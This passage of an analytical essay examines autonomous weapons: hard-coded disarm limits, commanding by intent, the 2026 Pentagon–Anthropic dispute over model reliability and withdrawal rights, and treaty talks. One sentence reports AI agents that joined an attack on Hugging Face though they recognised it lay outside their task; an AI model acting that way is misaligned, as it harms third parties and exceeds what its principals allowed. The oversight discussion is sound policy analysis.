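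A clock and a position check, both separate from the learned software, should enforce the weapon's limits. They can disarm it after ten minutes or if it leaves its permitted area, and engineers can test their few lines of ordinary code far more thoroughly than a neural network. The clock needs no signal, but jamming may disrupt the position check, so the weapon should also disarm if it loses its position.

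### Commanding by intent

Armies already direct people whose actions they cannot predict in detail. Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation and what they must not do, and lets them choose the method. Some military thinkers would direct autonomous weapons in the same way. A commander might order a group of drones to stop supplies reaching the front tonight and to keep the road to the hospital open. British doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand such higher-level intent, a standard no weapon of the time could meet.

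The idea is attractive because commanders wouldn't need to foresee every move, and the drones could continue when jamming cut their link. Language models can already take instructions in ordinary words. A surprising method would also matter less if the commander had set the required result and the prohibitions.

Statements of intent can be short only because subordinates fill in what they leave out. In *Army of None*, Scharre recalls a patrol in Afghanistan in 2004, when a small girl walked around his sniper team with some goats and, as the soldiers later realised, reported their position to the Taliban. He thinks the law of war would have allowed them to shoot her, since she was acting as a scout. None of them suggested it, even though their orders had not mentioned children. A commander who directs software by intent has to guess which of these unstated rules it has learned.

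A system may also understand an order and still not follow it. Some of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. People disobey too, but an army selects and trains officers for years before trusting them with broad orders, and it can relieve or prosecute them. After a software failure, the army can retrain the software but has no comparable way to hold it responsible.

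One part of mission command transfers better. After receiving an order, subordinates often explain their plan back to the commander, who corrects misunderstandings. A staff could do something similar by giving the software an order in 100 simulated versions of the night's operation, in which the hospital road, the weather and the position of civilians vary. If the drones block the hospital road in three of them, the commander learns of a problem she could not have found by reading the order, and she can add a firm limit, such as a zone in which the drones cannot arm. Intent can guide a weapon within such limits, but it is a poor replacement for them. A simple seeker that matches images to a list of vehicles cannot use intent at all, so an officer has to translate it into a list, an area and a time.

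### The Anthropic dispute: who judges reliability?

In 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, clashed over who may decide that AI is ready for such weapons. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first of the leading AI companies to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The department demanded permission for "all lawful use" of the company's model, Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The department then ordered that the company's products be removed from its systems within 180 days.

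Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports Hegseth's view that the company must allow any use the Pentagon considers lawful. He also argued that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Both sides were therefore worried about reliability, Anthropic because the model might attack the wrong thing and the department because it might stop working if its maker disapproved.

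The courts have disagreed about the law. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco set aside one designation, finding that the statute covers sabotage by an adversary, not a company's good-faith enforcement of its contract terms. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a second designation under a different statute. The majority considered the question to be "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge argued that the statute does not cover a company that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The judges were interpreting procurement law and did not decide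 whether Claude could choose targets safely.

Anthropic has seen how its models behave in many thousands of tests, including the runs in which they broke into real companies, and the department lacks that knowledge. The department knows what Anthropic does not, which is where it would use a weapon, for how long and against what. As the gun and the loitering weapon show, an error rate means little without that information. "Not reliable enough for autonomous weapons" is a strong argument against a loitering weapon over a town and a much weaker one against a gun over empty sea. A promise of "all lawful use" does not settle whether the software is good enough, because the lawfulness of a particular attack depends partly on how well the attacker can foresee its effects.

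The June memorandum requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify the AI that national security agencies rely on, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a supplier cannot withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it has safety concerns. An armed force has good reason to want this, since commanders cannot plan operations that depend on software somebody else may switch off. But the supplier may be the first to discover a fault, perhaps in a civilian version of the same model. If it can't withdraw the model, it should be required to report faults, and the force needs an official with the technical staff to act on those reports. Independent evaluators with access to both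 the model and the planned operating limits could judge reliability better than the supplier or the force alone.

### Legal reviews and two more years of talks

Other governments have the same question about weapons they will never be allowed to inspect. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review before development and another before fielding.

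To judge whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians, legal reviewers need to know how often it is wrong, where the force will use it and which version they are reviewing. A rifle's review can remain valid for decades, but a learning system may need a new one after its next update. States conduct these reviews themselves and do not have to publish them, so a rival cannot tell how strict they were.

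In November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a binding treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict other autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC argues that users who struggle to predict and limit a weapon's effects also struggle to obey the rules that protect civilians.

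Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements for an instrument. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that they left open whether it should be legally binding. Campaigners wanted the next conference to turn these elements into a protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

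The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries there supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement and said that a treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

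In years of talks, American and Russian diplomats have maintained that the existing law of war is sufficient. The United States argued in a 2018 paper for the talks that autonomy can spare civilians by making attacks more accurate, and that a broad ban would prevent this. Russia argued in 2017 that states could hardly regulate weapons of which no working examples existed. The American argument has some force, because a guided weapon that can recognise a bus and turn away is better than a shell that can't. A treaty should leave room for such weapons. The Russian argument is weaker now that drones in Ukraine may be choosing their own targets.

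Decisions under the CCW need consensus, so one government can block a treaty in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Governments that want a treaty could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN resolution that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiations. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter, but most of the countries building them would probably not join. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of the earlier treaties.

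### Can "unpredictable" be a legal test?

Taken literally, "unpredictable" describes every weapon, even an artillery shell. The ICRC's 2021 formula would ban autonomous weapons if their design or use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. The scope of that ban depends on how people interpret "sufficiently", so a government could call almost any weapon predictable enough, and its critics could dispute almost any such claim.

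Negotiators have already written a failure rate into this convention. Its 1996 rules on mines allow no more than one in 1,000 anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or from aircraft to still work as a mine after 120 days. A manufacturer could support such a claim by testing about 3,000 mines and finding none still active. The standard is workable because every mine has the same mechanism, nobody updates it, and the enemy gains little by interfering with it. None of this is true of a recognition system that engineers retrain every month for use against an enemy who keeps changing the targets. A treaty that allowed one error in 1,000 would also have to specify which kinds of error count and in which surroundings the limit applies.

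A better test would apply to each particular use of a weapon. Before activating it, the attacker would have to state what kinds of object it will attack, in what area and for how long, and how often it mistakes protected objects for targets. The evidence would have to come from the version being used, in conditions like those of the attack. If the attacker could not provide both, the use would be unlawful. The same weapon could be lawful over a fenced depot but unlawful over the town next to it.

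The test would add a duty to have the evidence beforehand, which existing law leaves vague. American and Russian diplomats could still object that it adds nothing, because the law of war already prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit. A harder problem is that outsiders would seldom see the evidence, and a government could exaggerate it. Outsiders could more easily check whether a weapon stayed within its limits. Without access to its software, investigators can often establish whether it struck outside its declared area or hours after it should have disarmed.

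A weapon that keeps learning by itself after activation would almost always fail the test, because nobody can have tested the version that attacks. A ban on such weapons would be narrower than the ICRC wants, and states could not easily verify it. But armed forces would give up little at present, since the models on most drones in Ukraine stay fixed between updates. A ban would also be easier to agree on now than after somebody has fielded such a weapon in large numbers.
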